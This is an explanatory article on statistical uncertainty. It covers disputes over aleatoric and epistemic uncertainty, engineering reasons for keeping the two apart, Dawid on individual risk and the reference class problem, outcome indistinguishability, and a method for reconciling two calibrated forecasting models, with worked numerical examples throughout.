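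The ICLR review describes a related conflict between definitions. Suppose a model has ruled out every value of θ except 0 and 1. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities differ would put it at its maximum, while those who measure it by how many possibilities remain would put it close to zero. Researchers also disagree about the error of a model that is too simple. More data won't remove this error, which suggests that it is aleatoric, but a better model will, which suggests that it is epistemic. In practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates may hardly differ. The review cites a comparison of twelve methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the two ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

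*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces much of the confusion to researchers who mix up a model's predictions with the process that generates the data. The "aleatoric" part of the formula is only the model's estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose someone who considers every bias equally likely tosses a two-headed coin ten times. After ten heads, the total variance is 0.076, and the formula assigns 0.071 of it, or 92%, to the aleatoric part. But after 1,000 heads the total is only 0.001, so nearly all of the uncertainty was reducible. The estimate was too high because it still included a chance of tails, which the coin can't produce.

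*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* instead compares the current uncertainty with the uncertainty expected after endless new data. To do this, the researcher has to specify how much each kind of mistake matters, how the model learns, and which data someone will collect. In the gene example, the whole 0.09 is irreducible if the statistician plans to collect only more ages and weights, and reducible if she plans to collect genetic tests. Nobody has endless data, so in practice it is more useful to estimate how much a limited amount would reduce the uncertainty.

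A model's own errors can also be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the temperature in a valley varies around its true average with a variance of 4, and a model's average is one degree too high. The model's squared errors will average 5, so if it learns the noise variance from them, it will estimate 5, of which 1 is approximation error.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, show this in neural networks. They generated data from a curve that swings up and down more than seven times on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. The networks did not fit the swings. On the left, where a better model could have removed most of the error, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was much too high and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low.

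### Why engineers keep the distinction

These problems don't make the distinction useless. Someone who has to make a forecast immediately may not care why she is uncertain, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that people can often postpone a decision or collect more data first. The doctor can order a genetic test because she knows what she is missing. The ICLR review recommends keeping both words, as long as researchers explain exactly what they mean by them.

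Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a more important reason, which is that a shared unknown makes events dependent. Suppose a platform hangs from two cables, either of which could hold it alone. An engineer is 90% sure that the cables come from a sound batch and will never break. If they come from a bad batch, each has a 20% chance of breaking. Her probability that a given cable will break is therefore 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If she treats the two breaks as independent, she will calculate a 0.04% chance that the platform falls. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, ten times higher.

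Li and colleagues give the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is 0.27%. But if the engineer knows only that the average strength is between 45 and 55, the probability of failure could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1%. Testing more material would narrow this range, but it wouldn't reduce the variation between structures. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee wanted earthquake analysts to present the two kinds of uncertainty separately to users of their results, and to show the epistemic part in full.

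### Whose probability is it?

The statistician's 10% is the frequency of the disease in a population, and it is not obviously the probability that any one person, such as Alice, will fall ill. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she carried a faulty gene, BRCA1, and that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, though the risk is different for each woman. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, thinks the number came from the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in BRCA1 or a related gene. That figure described a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to treat it as her own risk.

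The difficulty is the reference class problem that frequentists face, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. Anyone belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome can differ from group to group. Dawid's example is a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students failed statistics. Someone who knew only the first figure could reasonably give Karl a 10% probability of failing, and someone who knew only the second could reasonably say 40%. It is not at all obvious how someone who knew both figures should combine them.

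Using a narrower class doesn't solve the problem. To estimate the probability that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer could look at people of the same age and sex who smoke, drink and exercise as much as he does. Each added detail makes the group smaller, until only Sam is left. The frequency might settle at a stable value before then, which Dawid calls a "deep" risk, but he sees little evidence that it does. For the disease caused by a gene, the frequency would settle at 0 or 100%.

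*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the reference class problem. The metaphysical version arises for theories that give each event one true probability, and the epistemic version is about which class a forecaster should use. The paper regards probabilities as things that models construct, and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. This removes the metaphysical version, because on this view there is no true probability to find. But an insurer still has to choose a class to set Sam's premium, and the choice will affect what he pays.

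Dawid also tries the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against frequencies. A forecaster has to be calibrated overall and in every group that someone could select using the information she had. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass all these tests, their forecasts must become nearly identical in the long run. So the information and the outcomes together almost determine the probabilities, but only in the limit. Changing the forecast for Sam alone would not make either forecaster fail. Oakes also showed that no method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass.

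These probabilities are relative to the forecaster's information. The statistician who gives everyone 10% can pass every test that uses only age, sex and weight. A forecaster with the genetic results must give each person 0% or 100%, and her forecasts average 10% over the same people. Dawid concludes that a forecaster can properly use probabilities between 0 and 1 even if she believes the world is deterministic. He also denies that objective individual risks exist, but his argument doesn't establish this, since a radium atom could have a chance of decaying even if no group of atoms determined that chance exactly. His argument does show that group data can't reveal which probability is Sam's own.

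People sometimes try to express doubt about an individual as a margin of error. In a critique of tools that predict whether offenders will be violent, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke considered a card game that a player wins 75% of the time. For a single deal, they calculated a 95% margin of error from 12% to 99%. Dawid calls this a misuse of the method. The player knows that the probability of winning is exactly 75%. He doesn't know whether he will win this deal, and a margin of error around the 75% doesn't describe that uncertainty.

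### Forecasts that no specified test can tell from the truth

If nobody can observe Alice's own probability, forecasters need another standard. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed one in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). A tester receives a description of a randomly chosen person and an outcome, "ill" or "healthy". The outcome is either what happened to that person or a simulated draw from the forecast probability. The tester applies a fixed rule and answers "real" or "simulated". The forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth, for a given set of rules, if each rule's rate of answering "real" differs between the two kinds of outcome by no more than ε, a small tolerance chosen in advance.

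The forecast of 10% for everyone passes any rule that uses only age, sex and weight, but it fails a rule that uses the gene. Under this rule, the tester answers "real" whenever the illness matches the gene, meaning that a carrier is ill or a non-carrier is healthy. Real outcomes always match, while simulated ones match with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. The difference of 18 percentage points is far above any reasonable tolerance.

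Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the standard, which differ in how much the tester can learn about the forecasts. In the weakest, she sees only the person and the outcome, and in the strongest she can examine the program that produced the forecasts. All four apply whether the real probabilities are all 0 and 1 or lie somewhere in between. Forecasts that pass are therefore as good as the real probabilities for the specified tests, but passing doesn't show that anyone's outcome was undetermined.

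### Reconciling two models

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different probabilities. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) explains that when data are limited, many sets of individual probabilities can fit them equally well. This matters in decisions about housing, jobs and credit. For example, a bank might approve a loan using one model and refuse it using another that is just as accurate.

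Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein present a remedy in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Suppose a population consists of four equal groups, and an illness strikes 10% of young non-smokers, 30% of young smokers, 30% of old non-smokers and 50% of old smokers. One model uses only age and predicts a 20% risk for the young and 40% for the old. The other uses only smoking and predicts 20% for non-smokers and 40% for smokers. Both are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.20, but for Alice, a young smoker, the first predicts 20% and the second predicts 40%.

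The two models' disagreement is useful because it identifies a group for which at least one of them must be wrong. Their predictions for young smokers differ by 20 points, so at least one must be off by 10 points or more. The frequency in the data is 30%, so both are off by 10 points, and the modellers can correct both to 30%. They can correct the predictions for old non-smokers in the same way. The two models then agree about everyone, and each model's Brier score improves to 0.195.

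With more complicated models, the modellers repeat this step. They find the people about whom the two models differ substantially and split them into those for whom the first model's forecast is higher and those for whom it is lower. In each group, they compare each model's average forecast with the frequency of the outcome, then shift the forecasts of whichever model is further off. Each correction lowers that model's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end after a limited number of steps, with the two models nearly agreeing about nearly everyone. The modellers need enough data to estimate the frequency in each group reliably, but they don't need to know anybody's true probability.

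Models that agree can still be wrong. In the example, both models give young non-smokers a probability of 20%, although only 10% of them fall ill. The method didn't correct this because the models never disagreed about that group. A third model that used both age and smoking would disagree with them, and reconciling all three would remove the error.
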